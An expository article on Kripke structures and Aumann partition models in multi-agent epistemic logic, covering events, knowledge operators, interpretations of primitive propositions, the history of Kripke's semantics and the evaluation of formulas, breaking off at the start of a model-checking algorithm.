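# Kripke structures for multi-agent epistemic logic and the interpretation of primitive propositions

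## States, events and information partitions

Epistemic logic deals with knowledge and belief. Its multi-agent form covers several knowers, called agents, and can describe both what Alice knows about the weather and what she knows about Bob's knowledge of it. The field's standard mathematical object is the Kripke structure, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. Its most common form consists of a set of states, which are the ways things might be; for each agent, a division of those states into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart; and an interpretation, which specifies the states at which a basic sentence such as "it is sunny" is true.

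Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists normally work with all three components of a Kripke structure. Game theorists and economists mostly leave out the interpretation, and let agents know sets of states instead of sentences. Much of the theory is the same either way, which raises the question of what the interpretation is for. It helps to start with the model that remains without it, the partition model, which many authors call an Aumann structure after the game theorist Robert Aumann.

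### States and events

A state, or possible world, is one way things might be, complete in the sense that it includes everything that matters to the problem being modelled. It can leave out the rest. In a poker game, a state can be a deal of the cards. *A Model for Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), a textbook chapter on both the logicians' and the economists' approach, uses a smaller game with three cards, A, B and C. Agents 1 and 2 get one card each, and the third stays face down. (A,B) is the deal in which agent 1 holds A and agent 2 holds B. There are six possible deals, so the set of all states, $S$, has six members.

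An event is a set of states, and it holds at exactly the states it contains. The event that agent 1 holds A is {(A,B), (A,C)}, and the event that agent 2 holds B is {(A,B), (C,B)}. The term comes from probability theory and is slightly misleading, since nothing has to happen. Any condition met at some states and not at others defines an event, including the condition that an agent knows something.

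Intersection expresses "and", and complement expresses "not". The intersection of the two events above is {(A,B)}, the one deal in which agent 1 holds A and agent 2 holds B. The complement of the first event is the set of all states in $S$ outside it, which are the four deals in which agent 1 does not hold A. Union expresses "or", which can be defined from the other two because "E or F" is equivalent to "not (not-E and not-F)". When one event is a subset of another, the second holds wherever the first does, so inclusion expresses "if the first, then the second". The event $S$ always holds, and the empty set ∅ never holds. A model with $n$ states has $2^n$ events, so the card game has 64 and a model with three states has eight.

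### Partitions and cells

Agent 1 sees only one card. If the deal is (A,B), agent 1 cannot tell it from (A,C), but can tell it from the four deals in which agent 1 holds something else. So from agent 1's point of view the six deals fall into three pairs:

- {(A,B), (A,C)}, where agent 1 holds A;
- {(B,A), (B,C)}, where agent 1 holds B;
- {(C,A), (C,B)}, where agent 1 holds C.

This is agent 1's information partition, $P_1$. Agent 2's partition groups the deals by their second card instead. A partition of $S$ is a collection of non-empty, non-overlapping subsets, called cells, that together cover $S$. Each state $s$ therefore lies in exactly one of agent $i$'s cells, written $P_i(s)$.

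Fagin and colleagues point out that a model of the actual deal (A,B) must include (B,C), even though both agents can rule it out, since agent 1 holds an A and agent 2 does not hold a C. Agent 1 considers (A,C) possible, and in (A,C) agent 2 would consider (B,C) possible. Without (B,C), the model would misrepresent what agent 1 thinks agent 2 might be thinking. The need to include such deals is the main way in which a model for several agents differs from a list of the deals each agent considers possible.

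Logicians usually describe the same thing with a relation between states instead of a partition. Write $s \sim_i t$ when agent $i$ cannot tell $s$ from $t$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has a homely example. Zoe cannot see into the yard. If there is a hen in it, she hears it clucking; if there is a dog, it never barks. She cannot tell "hen and dog" from "hen only", nor "dog only" from "empty yard", but she can tell either of the first two from either of the last two. Her relation has three properties:

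- It is *reflexive*: $s \sim_i s$, because no information could let her tell a state from itself.
- It is *symmetric*: if $s \sim_i t$ then $t \sim_i s$.
- It is *transitive*: if $s \sim_i t$ and $t \sim_i u$, then $s \sim_i u$.

A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an equivalence relation. Transitivity is the most doubtful of these properties. Someone shown a long row of very similar shades of red may be unable to tell any shade from its neighbor but easily tell the first from the last. Transitivity does hold if "cannot tell apart" means "has exactly the same information in both states", which is the reading used in the partition model.

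Partitions and equivalence relations carry the same information. Given a partition, let $s \sim_i t$ whenever $P_i(s) = P_i(t)$. Given an equivalence relation, let $P_i(s)$ be the set of all states related to $s$. By reflexivity, $s \in P_i(s)$, so these sets cover $S$. If $P_i(s)$ and $P_i(t)$ share a state $x$, then $s \sim_i x$ and $t \sim_i x$, so $s \sim_i t$ by symmetry and transitivity. Any state related to one is then related to the other, so overlapping sets are identical and the sets form a partition. Converting one way and then back returns the original, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Logicians tend to draw the relation as lines between dots, while game theorists tend to draw the partition as boxes.

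### Knowledge as an operation on events

Given an agent's partition, one line defines the agent's knowledge:

$$\mathbf{K}_i(E) = \{s \in S : P_i(s) \subseteq E\}$$

Agent $i$ knows $E$ at state $s$ if $E$ holds at every state that $i$ cannot tell apart from $s$. $\mathbf{K}_i(E)$ is the set of all states where $i$ knows $E$. Equivalently, it is the union of $i$'s cells that lie entirely inside $E$.

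In the card game, let $F$ be the event that agent 2 holds B or C. It contains (A,B), (A,C), (B,C) and (C,B). Only one of agent 1's three cells, {(A,B), (A,C)}, lies inside $F$; each of the other two contains a state outside $F$. So $\mathbf{K}_1(F)$ = {(A,B), (A,C)}, the event that agent 1 holds A. This is the right answer, since a player who holds A can be sure that the opponent doesn't.

Several properties of knowledge follow immediately. A state always belongs to its own cell, so if $P_i(s) \subseteq E$, then $s$ is in $E$, which means that whatever an agent knows is true. $\mathbf{K}_i(E)$ is a union of whole cells, so applying $\mathbf{K}_i$ again changes nothing, and an agent who knows $E$ knows that they know it. The complement of $\mathbf{K}_i(E)$ is also a union of whole cells, so an agent who does not know $E$ knows that they do not know it. If $E \subseteq F$, any cell inside $E$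 is also inside $F$, so agents know every consequence of what they know. Logicians call these the S5 properties, after the axiom system S5.

The last two are a lot to ask of a real person. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge this. On their reading, an agent "knows" whatever follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) instead uses the term "hard information" for information that is never false and that no later news can overturn, and notes that people say "knowledge" for want of a better term.

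### A model with three states

Fagin and colleagues also give an example that is small enough to work through by hand but shows most of what can happen between two agents. It has three states, $S = \{s, t, u\}$. Agent 1 cannot tell $s$ from $t$, so its cells are $\{s,t\}$ and $\{u\}$. Agent 2 cannot tell $s$ from $u$, so its cells are $\{s,u\}$ and $\{t\}$. One event in this example is $E = \{s,u\}$.

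| State | Agent 1's cell | Agent 2's cell | Does E = {s,u} hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | {s,t} | {s,u} | yes |
| t | {s,t} | {t} | no |
| u | {u} | {s,u} | yes |

Agent 1's cell $\{u\}$ lies inside $E$, but the cell $\{s,t\}$ does not, because $t$ is not in $E$. So $\mathbf{K}_1(E) = \{u\}$. At $s$ the event holds, but agent 1 does not know it because agent 1 cannot distinguish $s$ from $t$. Agent 2's cell $\{s,u\}$ is exactly $E$, and $\{t\}$ is outside it, so $\mathbf{K}_2(E) = \{s,u\}$ and agent 2 knows $E$ wherever it holds.

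Since $\mathbf{K}_1(E)$ is itself an event, agent 2 can know it or fail to know it, and the same definition decides which. At $u$ both agents know $E$. Does agent 2 know that agent 1 knows it? We need $\mathbf{K}_2(\mathbf{K}_1(E)) = \mathbf{K}_2(\{u\})$. Neither of agent 2's cells lies inside $\{u\}$: the cell $\{s,u\}$ is too big and $\{t\}$ is somewhere else. So

$$\mathbf{K}_2(\mathbf{K}_1(E)) = \varnothing$$

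and there is no state at which agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows $E$. The other order gives a different result. $\mathbf{K}_1(\mathbf{K}_2(E)) = \mathbf{K}_1(\{s,u\}) = \{u\}$, so at $u$ agent 1 does know that agent 2 knows. Two people can both know a thing and be in quite different positions regarding each other, and three states are enough to show it.

### Where the two traditions come from

Logicians studied knowledge formally before the partition model appeared. G. H. von Wright began this work in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it a basis in possible worlds. For Hintikka, attributing knowledge to someone divides the possible worlds into those compatible with what the person knows and those that are not. In the partition model, the worlds compatible with what agent $i$ knows at $s$ form the cell $P_i(s)$. Around the time of Hintikka's book, several people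 were developing possible-worlds semantics for other purposes, mainly to analyse necessity and possibility. Fagin and colleagues credit Kripke's 1963 work with giving the semantics its present form.

Hintikka's own system did not use partitions, though. According to the textbook chapter *Epistemic logic* (2009), it is a reading of the weaker system S4, in which agents know what they know but need not know what they don't know. Its accessibility relation is reflexive and transitive but need not be symmetric, so it may not partition the states into cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on epistemic logic traces the reading of knowledge as indistinguishability back at least to Daniel Lehmann in 1984.

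By then, game theory already used partitions. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) had introduced them in four pages, and none of its eight references is on logic. Its theorem says that if two people start from the same probabilities, receive different private information, and have common knowledge of their revised probabilities for some event, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Aumann published this "with some diffidence" because he found it mathematically trivial once the framework was in place. The framework has arguably had as much influence as the theorem. In it, person 1 "knows" an event if the event includes person 1's cell, which is equivalent to the definition of $\mathbf{K}_1$.

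Aumann also gave a four-state example in which two people know each other's probabilities for an event but still disagree, which shows that the theorem needs more than this knowledge. The states α, β, γ and δ are equally likely. Person 1's cells are {α,β} and {γ,δ}, and person 2's are {α,β,γ} and {δ}. The event is {α,δ}, and the true state is α. Person 1 gives the event probability 1/2, since it contains one of the two states in {α,β}. Person 2 gives it 1/3, since it contains one of the three states in {α,β,γ}. Person 2 knows person 1's probability because it is 1/2 in both of person 1's cells. Person 1 knows person 2's probability because it is 1/3 throughout {α,β,γ}, which includes all of person 1's cell {α,β}.

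Let $G$ = {α,β,γ} be the event that person 2's number is 1/3. Then $\mathbf{K}_1(G)$ = {α,β}. Neither of person 2's cells fits inside {α,β}, so $\mathbf{K}_2(\mathbf{K}_1(G))$ is empty, which means that person 2 never knows that person 1 knows $G$. When $G$ holds, person 2 cannot rule out γ, and at γ person 1 cannot rule out δ, where person 2's number is 1.

These definitions are still in common use after fifty years. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, start from the same partitions and knowledge operator, then generalize the probabilities. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) replaces each person's partition with a σ-algebra, which is more general. A σ-algebra is a family of events closed under complement and countable union.

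### What the partition model leaves out

In the card game, it was obvious which set was the event that agent 1 holds A only because the states had names like (A,B). Those names are not part of the partition model. If we call the six deals 1 to 6 instead, every cell and every value of $\mathbf{K}_i$ stays the same, but nothing records which agent holds which card. Game theorists who want to talk about what players do have to add this kind of information to the model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of games, a model has states, partitions and a function that assigns to each state the strategies the players choose there. Without that function, one cannot identify the event that Ann plays "up".

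The states in the three-state model have no descriptive names. Fagin and colleagues take $\{s,u\}$ to be the states where it is sunny in San Francisco, but it could also be the states where a coin has landed heads, or where it is *not* sunny, and all the calculations above would stay the same. The states and the two partitions are enough to establish that agent 2 knows the set $\{s,u\}$ at $s$ and that agent 1 does not, but the model needs an interpretation to identify this set with "it is sunny".

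## Primitive propositions and their interpretation

An interpretation connects sentences with states, so we need a language for the sentences before we can define an interpretation. English is adequate for "it is sunny", but English descriptions of what one person knows about another's knowledge are hard to follow. Logicians therefore use a small artificial language with a strict grammar.

### The formal language

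The language starts from a non-empty set $\Phi$ of primitive propositions, which are letters such as $p$, $q$ and $p'$. Each letter stands for a basic fact, such as that it is sunny in San Francisco or that Alice's forehead is muddy. A letter has no internal structure, so if $p$ stands for "it is sunny and warm", the rules for "and" do not apply to the "and" inside it.

Three rules determine which strings of symbols are sentences of the language, or formulas:

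- Every primitive proposition is a formula.
- If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are formulas, then so are $\neg\varphi$ ("not $\varphi$"), $(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ ("$\varphi$ and $\psi$") and, for each agent $i$, $K_i\varphi$ ("agent $i$ knows $\varphi$").
- Nothing else is a formula.

The Greek letters are not symbols of the language. They stand for any formula whatever. Starting from $p$ we can build $K_1p$, then $K_2K_1p$, then $\neg K_2K_1p$, and then $K_1p \wedge \neg K_2K_1p$: agent 1 knows $p$, but agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows it. (It is usual to leave off the outermost parentheses. The inner ones matter, since $K_1(p \wedge q)$ and $K_1p \wedge q$ mean different things.)

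Logicians define the other connectives as shorthand, writing $\varphi \vee \psi$ ("or") for $\neg(\neg\varphi \wedge \neg\psi)$, $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$ ("if $\varphi$ then $\psi$") for $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$, and $\varphi \Leftrightarrow \psi$ for $(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi) \wedge (\psi \Rightarrow \varphi)$. The word *true* can abbreviate some fixed tautology such as $p \vee \neg p$, and *false* its negation. Because these are only abbreviations, a definition or proof that goes through the formulas by type needs only four cases: letters, negations, conjunctions and formulas that begin with $K_i$.

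Possibility needs no new symbol either. Agent $i$ considers $\varphi$ possible if $i$ does not know it to be false, which is $\neg K_i\neg\varphi$. And $K_i\varphi \vee K_i\neg\varphi$ means that $i$ knows whether $\varphi$. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* shows how far this goes with a tangle from the Watergate scandal. Let agent 1 be John Dean, agent 2 Richard Nixon, and $p$ the claim that James McCord carried out the burglary. Dean wonders whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows $p$, and can't settle it:

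$$\neg K_1\neg(K_2K_1K_2p) \wedge \neg K_1\neg(\neg K_2K_1K_2p)$$

In words, Dean considers it possible that Nixon has this knowledge and also possible that Nixon lacks it. The language cannot express "for every" or "there is", so the textbook's example of Alice knowing the governor of each state has no convenient translation.

A formula is a string of symbols, not a set of states. *Why Bother With Syntax?* (Halpern, 2018) stresses this distinction because the notation makes the two easy to confuse. The symbol $K_1$ goes in front of a formula to make a longer formula, while the bold $\mathbf{K}_1$ is a function that takes a set of states and returns a set of states. We can measure the length of the formula $K_1K_2p$ or count its $K$s, but we can't count the $K$s in the event $\{u\}$, because in the three-state model with $E = \{s,u\}$ that event is both $\mathbf{K}_1(E)$ and $\mathbf{K}_1(\mathbf{K}_2(E))$.

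Formulas also can't be events of that model, because there are too many of them. Even with one primitive proposition and one agent, there are infinitely many formulas ($p$, $K_1p$, $K_1K_1p$ and so on), while three states give only eight events. Halpern finds that some game theorists rely on strings without acknowledging it, since they reason by induction on the structure of what they call epistemic expressions, which only makes sense if the expressions are strings.

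### Adding an interpretation to a partition model

A Kripke structure is a partition model together with an interpretation of the letters:

$$M = (S, P_1, \dots, P_n, \pi)$$

The set $S$ must be nonempty. The new component, $\pi$, specifies whether each letter in $\Phi$ is true at each state in $S$. It needs to cover only the letters, because an inductive definition then determines the truth of longer formulas. *A Model for Knowledge* uses equivalence relations instead of the partitions.

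Many modal logicians have a separate name for a Kripke structure without $\pi$. In *Kripke completeness revisited*, Negri calls a set of worlds with a relation on it a Kripke *frame*, and a frame with a valuation (another word for an interpretation) a Kripke *model*. An Aumann structure is a frame in this sense, with one equivalence relation per agent.

Authors write the interpretation in several ways, sometimes with the same symbol. In *A Model for Knowledge*, $\pi(s)$ is a truth assignment, a function from letters to truth values. Halpern (1999), in *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic*, instead uses a function $\pi(s,p)$ of both the state and the letter. Authors also commonly draw a structure as a graph, with a dot for each state, and label each dot with the letters that are true there. Any letter missing from the label is false. The interpretation can also assign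 each letter an event, the set of states where it is true. The nLab page *geometric model for modal logics* defines a valuation $V$ this way, and Halpern's 2018 paper does the same but calls the function $\pi$.

The card game shows how these fit together. *A Model for Knowledge* uses the letter $1A$ for "agent 1 holds card A", $2B$ for "agent 2 holds card B", and so on. With all six such letters, the interpretation is a table:

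| Deal | 1A | 1B | 1C | 2A | 2B | 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | true | false | false | false | true | false |
| (A,C) | true | false | false | false | false | true |
| (B,A) | false | true | false | true | false | false |
| (B,C) | false | true | false | false | false | true |
| (C,A) | false | false | true | true | false | false |
| (C,B) | false | false | true | false | true | false |

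Each row is the truth assignment at one state, and each entry is a value of $\pi(s,p)$. The label of (A,B) is the list of letters with "true" in its row, $1A$ and $2B$. Each column gives an event. In the column for $1A$, "true" appears at (A,B) and (A,C), so $V(1A)$ = {(A,B), (A,C)}. If we rename the deals 1 to 6, we can still find the event that agent 1 holds A by looking down that column.

### From truth values to events and back

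To turn truth values into events, let

$$V(p) = \{s \in S : \pi(s,p) = \text{true}\}$$

To go the other way, let $\pi(s,p)$ be true if $s \in V(p)$ and false if $s \notin V(p)$. A footnote in Halpern's 2018 paper gives the first conversion, notes that there is one in the other direction, and concludes that the approaches are equivalent. The conclusion is right, but to prove it we also have to check that each conversion undoes the other, because a conversion can lose information. For example, if we converted every $\pi$ into the $V$ that assigns the empty set to every letter, we could not recover $\pi$.

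Start with any $\pi$, convert it to $V$, and convert $V$ back to a function $\pi'$. For every state $s$ and letter $p$,

$$\pi'(s,p) = \text{true} \iff s \in V(p) \iff \pi(s,p) = \text{true}$$

So $\pi'$ and $\pi$ have the value true for exactly the same pairs. The only other value is false, so they also agree on the remaining pairs, and $\pi' = \pi$.

Now start with any $V$, convert it to $\pi$, and convert $\pi$ back to $V'$. For every letter $p$,

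$$V'(p) = \{s : \pi(s,p) = \text{true}\} = \{s : s \in V(p)\} = V(p)$$

Labels work the same way, since $p$ is in the label of $s$ exactly when $s$ is in $V(p)$. Each of these forms records the set of pairs $(s,p)$ such that $p$ is true at $s$.

The proof does not use the partitions, and both $S$ and $\Phi$ can be infinite. But it does require that there be exactly two truth values and that every letter have one of them at every state. If $p$ had no value at some states, $V(p)$ would still contain the states where $p$ is true, but we could not recover $\pi$, because we could not tell whether $p$ is false or has no value at a state outside $V(p)$.

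Going from $V$ to $\pi$ also assumes that each state either belongs to $V(p)$ or does not. Few mathematicians would worry about this, but Negri explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that a valuation must be "actually given", so that each letter either holds or fails at each world.

This equivalence is nearly as old as the semantics. Goldblatt reports in the history *Mathematical Modal Logic* that Kripke defined a proposition in 1963 as a function from worlds to truth values, which is a column in the table. In 1966 John Lemmon used the formula above for $V(p)$ to match Kripke's models with algebras whose elements are sets of worlds. The value of a letter in such an algebra is a set of worlds.

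The table has $|S| \cdot |\Phi|$ entries, each with two possible values, so there are $2^{|S| \cdot |\Phi|}$ interpretations. We get the same number by choosing one of the $2^{|S|}$ events for each letter, or one of the $2^{|\Phi|}$ truth assignments for each state. For the card game, the number is $2^{36}$, about 69 billion, and only one of these interpretations gives all six letters their intended meanings. Under nearly all the others, an agent holds two cards or none in at least one deal.

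One letter on three states has $2^3 = 8$ interpretations, one for each event. That is few enough to go through them all. In the three-state model, agent 1's cells are $\{s,t\}$ and $\{u\}$, and agent 2's are $\{s,u\}$ and $\{t\}$. The states at which each agent knows $p$ come from applying $\mathbf{K}_1$ and $\mathbf{K}_2$ to $V(p)$:

| V(p) | Agent 1 knows p at | Agent 2 knows p at |
|---|---|---|
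| ∅ | no state | no state |
| {s} | no state | no state |
| {t} | no state | t |
| {u} | u | no state |
| {s,t} | s and t | t |
| {s,u} | u | s and u |
| {t,u} | u | t |
| {s,t,u} | every state | every state |

The partitions are the same in every row, but which agent is better informed about $p$ depends on $V(p)$. If $V(p) = \{s,t\}$, agent 1 knows $p$ wherever it is true, and agent 2 does not. If $V(p) = \{s,u\}$, the reverse holds.

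### States with the same label

*A Model for Knowledge* uses the interpretation $V(p) = \{s,u\}$, with $p$ standing for "it is sunny in San Francisco". So $s$ and $u$ have the same label and, since $p$ is the only letter, agree on every basic fact. This agreement alone doesn't make them the same state or allow us to delete one of them.

The textbook warns against treating two states as identical because they have the same label. The sun is shining at both $s$ and $u$, but agent 1 knows $p$ at $u$ and not at $s$. The formulas true at a state depend on its place in the partitions as well as on its label.

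Suppose we merge $s$ and $u$ anyway, leaving only the merged state $v$ and $t$. If agent 1 can tell these states apart, agent 1 always knows whether it is sunny; otherwise, agent 1 never knows. The structure can no longer contain both a sunny state where agent 1 knows that it is sunny and one where agent 1 doesn't. It also can't represent agent 2's knowledge at $s$, where agent 2 knows that it is sunny but not whether agent 1 knows. If agent 2 knows $p$ at $v$, then agent 2's cell there must be $\{v\}$, so agent 2 knows everything that is true at $v$, including whether agent 1 knows that it is sunny.

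The same reasoning works for any number of letters. Suppose that no two states in a structure have the same label, and that at state $s$ some agent knows the truth value of every letter. All the states in the agent's cell must then have the same label as $s$, so the cell is $\{s\}$ and the agent has no uncertainty. A structure without repeated labels therefore cannot represent a person who knows all the basic facts and is unsure only about what other people know. This situation is fairly common, and a logic for several agents should be able to represent it.

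Dean is in this situation, though the formula does not make it obvious. Dean considers it possible that Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows $p$. In any state where Nixon does know this, Dean knows that Nixon knows $p$. Dean knows the same things in every state of his cell, so he actually knows that Nixon knows $p$, and therefore knows $p$. If $p$ is the only primitive proposition, all the states in Dean's cell have the same label and differ only in what Nixon knows.

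Four states $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ are enough to model this. Dean's cells are $\{w,x\}$ and $\{y,z\}$, and Nixon's are $\{w\}$, $\{x,y\}$ and $\{z\}$. The proposition $p$ is false only at $z$, so $w$, $x$ and $y$ have the same label. At $w$, Nixon can rule out every other state and knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows $p$. At $x$, Nixon lacks this knowledge because Nixon cannot rule out $y$. At $y$, Dean cannot rule out $z$, where Nixon does not know $p$. Dean cannot tell $w$ from $x$, so at $w$ Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows $p$.

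### How Kripke separated worlds from assignments

Kripke's first models, published in a 1959 paper, did not allow repeated labels. He changed the definition in a 1963 paper. Both papers are about necessity, not knowledge, so their language has a single operator □ ("necessarily") instead of a $K_i$ for each agent.

The idea began with truth tables, which ordinarily have one row for each way of assigning true and false to the primitive propositions. According to Goldblatt, Kripke began modelling the system S5 in 1956, while still at high school, using truth tables with missing rows. Each remaining row serves as a possible world, and "necessarily $p$" is true if $p$ is true in every such row.

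A model must be allowed to omit some rows of the truth table. A complete table always includes a row where $p$ is true, so "possibly $p$" would be true for every letter $p$ and would count as a law of logic, which it is not in S5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* (2010) discusses this problem in Rudolf Carnap's 1946 semantics, which always used the complete set of rows.

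In Kripke's 1959 paper, *A Completeness Theorem in Modal Logic*, a complete assignment gives the value T or F to every propositional variable. Because the paper also covers quantifiers, an assignment gives values to predicates and other variables too. A model is a pair (G, K), where K is a set of complete assignments and G is the member of K that represents the actual world. "Necessarily B" has the value T if every assignment in K gives B the value T. In a passage that Negri quotes, Kripke explains that modal logic leads us "not to a single assignment but to a set K of assignments".

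Antonelli (2018) notes in *Kripke's Modal Logic* that the 1959 paper has neither a relation between worlds nor a separate valuation function. It doesn't need a valuation function because each world is itself an assignment. The worlds form a set, and a set cannot contain the same member twice. In propositional logic, a 1959 model can therefore omit some rows of the truth table, but no two of its worlds can give all the letters the same values.

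Kripke (1963), in *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I*, lifted the restriction. The new model structure is a triple (G, K, R), where K is any non-empty set, G is a member of K, and R is a reflexive relation on K. A model on this structure is a function Φ(P, H) that assigns T or F to each letter P at each world H. Kripke's K corresponds to $S$, and Φ to $\pi$. Kripke explains that under the old definition "distinct worlds give distinct complete assignments", and that this was perhaps convenient for S5 but rather inconvenient for the wider family of systems the new paper covers.

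Requiring different worlds to have different assignments can be inconvenient. Suppose that $p$ is true but not necessary, though it could have been necessary. Take three worlds $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $p$ true only at $a$ and $b$. Let all three be possible relative to $a$, but only $b$ relative to $b$ and only $c$ relative to $c$. This relation is reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires. At $a$, $p is not necessary, because it is false at $c$, but it is possibly necessary, because it is necessary at $b$. If $p$ is the only letter, $a$ and $b$ have the same assignment. Without repeated assignments, $p$ could be true at only one world, where it would have to be both necessary and not necessary.

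Kripke may not have been the first to separate worlds from assignments. Cresswell (2016), in *Worlds and models in Bayart and Carnap*, points to a semantics for S5 that Arnould Bayart published in 1958, five years before Kripke's second paper. Bayart starts with two arbitrary non-empty sets, one of individuals and one of worlds, and defines an $n$-place "intensional relation" as a function from a world and $n$ individuals to T or F. When $n$ is zero, this is a function from worlds to truth values, which is what an interpretation gives a primitive proposition. Since Bayart's definition already contains the separation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim looks too strong. It credits Kripke alone, among the logicians then working on possible worlds, with treating worlds as simple points at which to evaluate formulas.

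Bayart's semantics covered only S5, though, and in S5 with a single operator, giving two worlds the same assignment adds nothing. Kripke proves in his 1963 paper that we can discard every world that can't be reached from G by a chain of R-steps, without changing the truth of any formula at the remaining worlds. If R is an equivalence relation, the remaining worlds are all possible relative to one another. "Necessarily B" then has the same truth value at all of them, so two worlds with the same assignment agree on every formula, and we can drop one.

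With two agents this argument fails, even if both have equivalence relations. If agent 1 were the only agent in the three-state model, $u$ would be unreachable from $s$, and we could discard it. But agent 2 cannot tell $s$ from $u$, so we have to keep $u$ even though it is outside agent 1's cell at $s$. The two states can then share a label and still differ in what agent 1 knows. The assumption that Kripke found convenient for S5 is therefore not harmless when there is a second agent.

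## How the truth of a formula is worked out at a state

An interpretation assigns truth values only to the primitive propositions. The truth of $K_1p$ or $\neg K_2K_1p$ at a state also depends on the partitions, so truth is defined inductively, using both the interpretation and the partitions. In the usual notation, $(M,s) \models \varphi$ means that the formula $\varphi$ is true at state $s$ of the structure $M$.

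### The four clauses

The definition has one clause for each kind of formula:

- $(M,s) \models p$ if and only if $\pi(s,p)$ = true. The input is a state and a letter, and the output is the entry for that pair in the table of the interpretation.
- $(M,s) \models \neg\varphi$ if and only if it is not the case that $(M,s) \models \varphi$. The input is the truth value of $\varphi$ at $s$, and the output is the opposite value.
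- $(M,s) \models \varphi \wedge \psi$ if and only if $(M,s) \models \varphi$ and $(M,s) \models \psi$. The input is two truth values at $s$. The output is true if both are true, and false otherwise.
- $(M,s) \models K_i\varphi$ if and only if $(M,t) \models \varphi$ for every $t$ in $P_i(s)$. The input is the truth value of $\varphi$ at every state in agent $i$'s cell. The output is true if all of these are true, and false if even one is false.

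Only the first clause uses the interpretation. The last clause is the only one that uses the partitions and the only one that may require truth values from states other than $s$. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's informal version of this clause, an agent knows $\varphi$ when the agent's information rules out every case in which $\varphi$ is false.

"Or" is an abbreviation defined using "not" and "and", so it needs no clause of its own. The clauses for "not" and "and" make $\varphi \vee \psi$ true at exactly the states where at least one of $\varphi$ and $\psi$ is true.

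### Why the clauses settle every formula

The clauses define the truth of a formula in terms of the truth of shorter formulas, so the definition is not circular. For example, the truth of $K_2\neg K_1p$ depends on that of $\neg K_1p$, which depends on $K_1p$, which depends on $p$, and the interpretation determines whether $p$ is true. Every formula is a finite string, so this process always ends at primitive propositions.

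Every formula has a truth value at every state, by induction on the structure of formulas. The interpretation $\pi$ gives each primitive proposition a truth value at every state. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have truth values at every state, then the last three clauses give truth values at every state to $\neg\varphi$, $\varphi \wedge \psi$ and $K_i\varphi$. These cases cover all formulas. The induction hypothesis has to cover every state because the truth value of $K_i\varphi$ at $s$ may depend on the value of $\varphi$ at other states.

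We also need each formula to have only one value at a state. The grammar helps ensure this, because every formula belongs to exactly one of the four kinds and breaks into parts in only one way, so only one clause applies to it. Without parentheses or a convention to replace them, $\neg p \wedge q$ could be either the negation of $p \wedge q$ or the conjunction of $\neg p$ and $q$. When $p$ and $q$ are both false, the negation is true and the conjunction is false.

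In *Theory Kripke*, Gammie (2011) wrote the definition for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This version defines truth as a recursive function with one line for each of the four kinds of formula and a fifth for common knowledge. Isabelle accepts such a function only after proving that the recursion stops.

The clause for negation makes the logic two-valued, meaning that exactly one of $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ is true at each state. An agent may not know which. At state $s$ of the three-state model, for example, $K_1p$ and $K_1\neg p$ are both false. This is possible because the negation of $K_1p$ is not $K_1\neg p$ but $\neg K_1p$, which is true at $s$.

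### A formula worked out in full

*A Model for Knowledge* sums up the situation at $s$ in a single formula:

$$p \wedge \neg K_1p \wedge K_2p \wedge K_1(K_2p \vee K_2\neg p) \wedge \neg K_2\neg K_1p$$

In that model, $p$ ("it is sunny in San Francisco") is true at $s$ and $u$. Agent 1's cells are $\{s,t\}$ and $\{u\}$, and agent 2's are $\{s,u\}$ and $\{t\}$. The formula's subformulas are the formulas that occur inside it and the formula itself. We can evaluate the formula by starting with $p$ and working up through them.

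| Subformula | s | t | u | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | true | false | true | the interpretation |
| $\neg p$ | false | true | false | the opposite of $p$ |
| $K_1p$ | false | false | true | $p$ throughout agent 1's cell |
| $\neg K_1p$ | true | true | false | the opposite of $K_1p$ |
| $K_2p$ | true | false | true | $p$ throughout agent 2's cell |
| $K_2\neg p$ | false | true | false | $\neg p$ throughout agent 2's cell |
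| $K_2p \vee K_2\neg p$ | true | true | true | at least one of the two rows above |
| $K_1(K_2p \vee K_2\neg p)$ | true | true | true | the row above, throughout agent 1's cell |
| $K_2\neg K_1p$ | false | true | false | $\neg K_1p$ throughout agent 2's cell |
| $\neg K_2\neg K_1p$ | true | false | true | the opposite of the row above |

The row for $K_2\neg K_1p$ is the easiest to get wrong. At $s$, agent 1 doesn't know that it is sunny, so $\neg K_1p$ is true there. But agent 2's cell at $s$ also contains $u$, where agent 1 does know that it is sunny, so $K_2\neg K_1p$ is false at $s$.

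All five parts of the long formula are true at $s$, so the whole formula is true there. It is false at $t$, where $p$ is false, and at $u$, where $\neg K_1p$ is false. The formula means that it is sunny, agent 1 doesn't know this and agent 2 does, agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny, and agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 doesn't know. According to the textbook, agent 1 therefore knows that it can find out about the weather by asking agent 2, provided that agent 2 is reliable.

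### The labelling algorithm

Filling in the table row by row is an algorithm that works for any finite structure. Computer scientists call the task it performs, deciding whether a given formula is true at a given state of a given structure, model checking. *Completeness and Complexity*, the chapter that follows *A Model for Knowledge* in the same textbook, describes the algorithm as a way of labelling states:

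1. List the subformulas of $\varphi$ from shortest to longest. Every formula then comes after its own parts, and $\varphi$ comes last.
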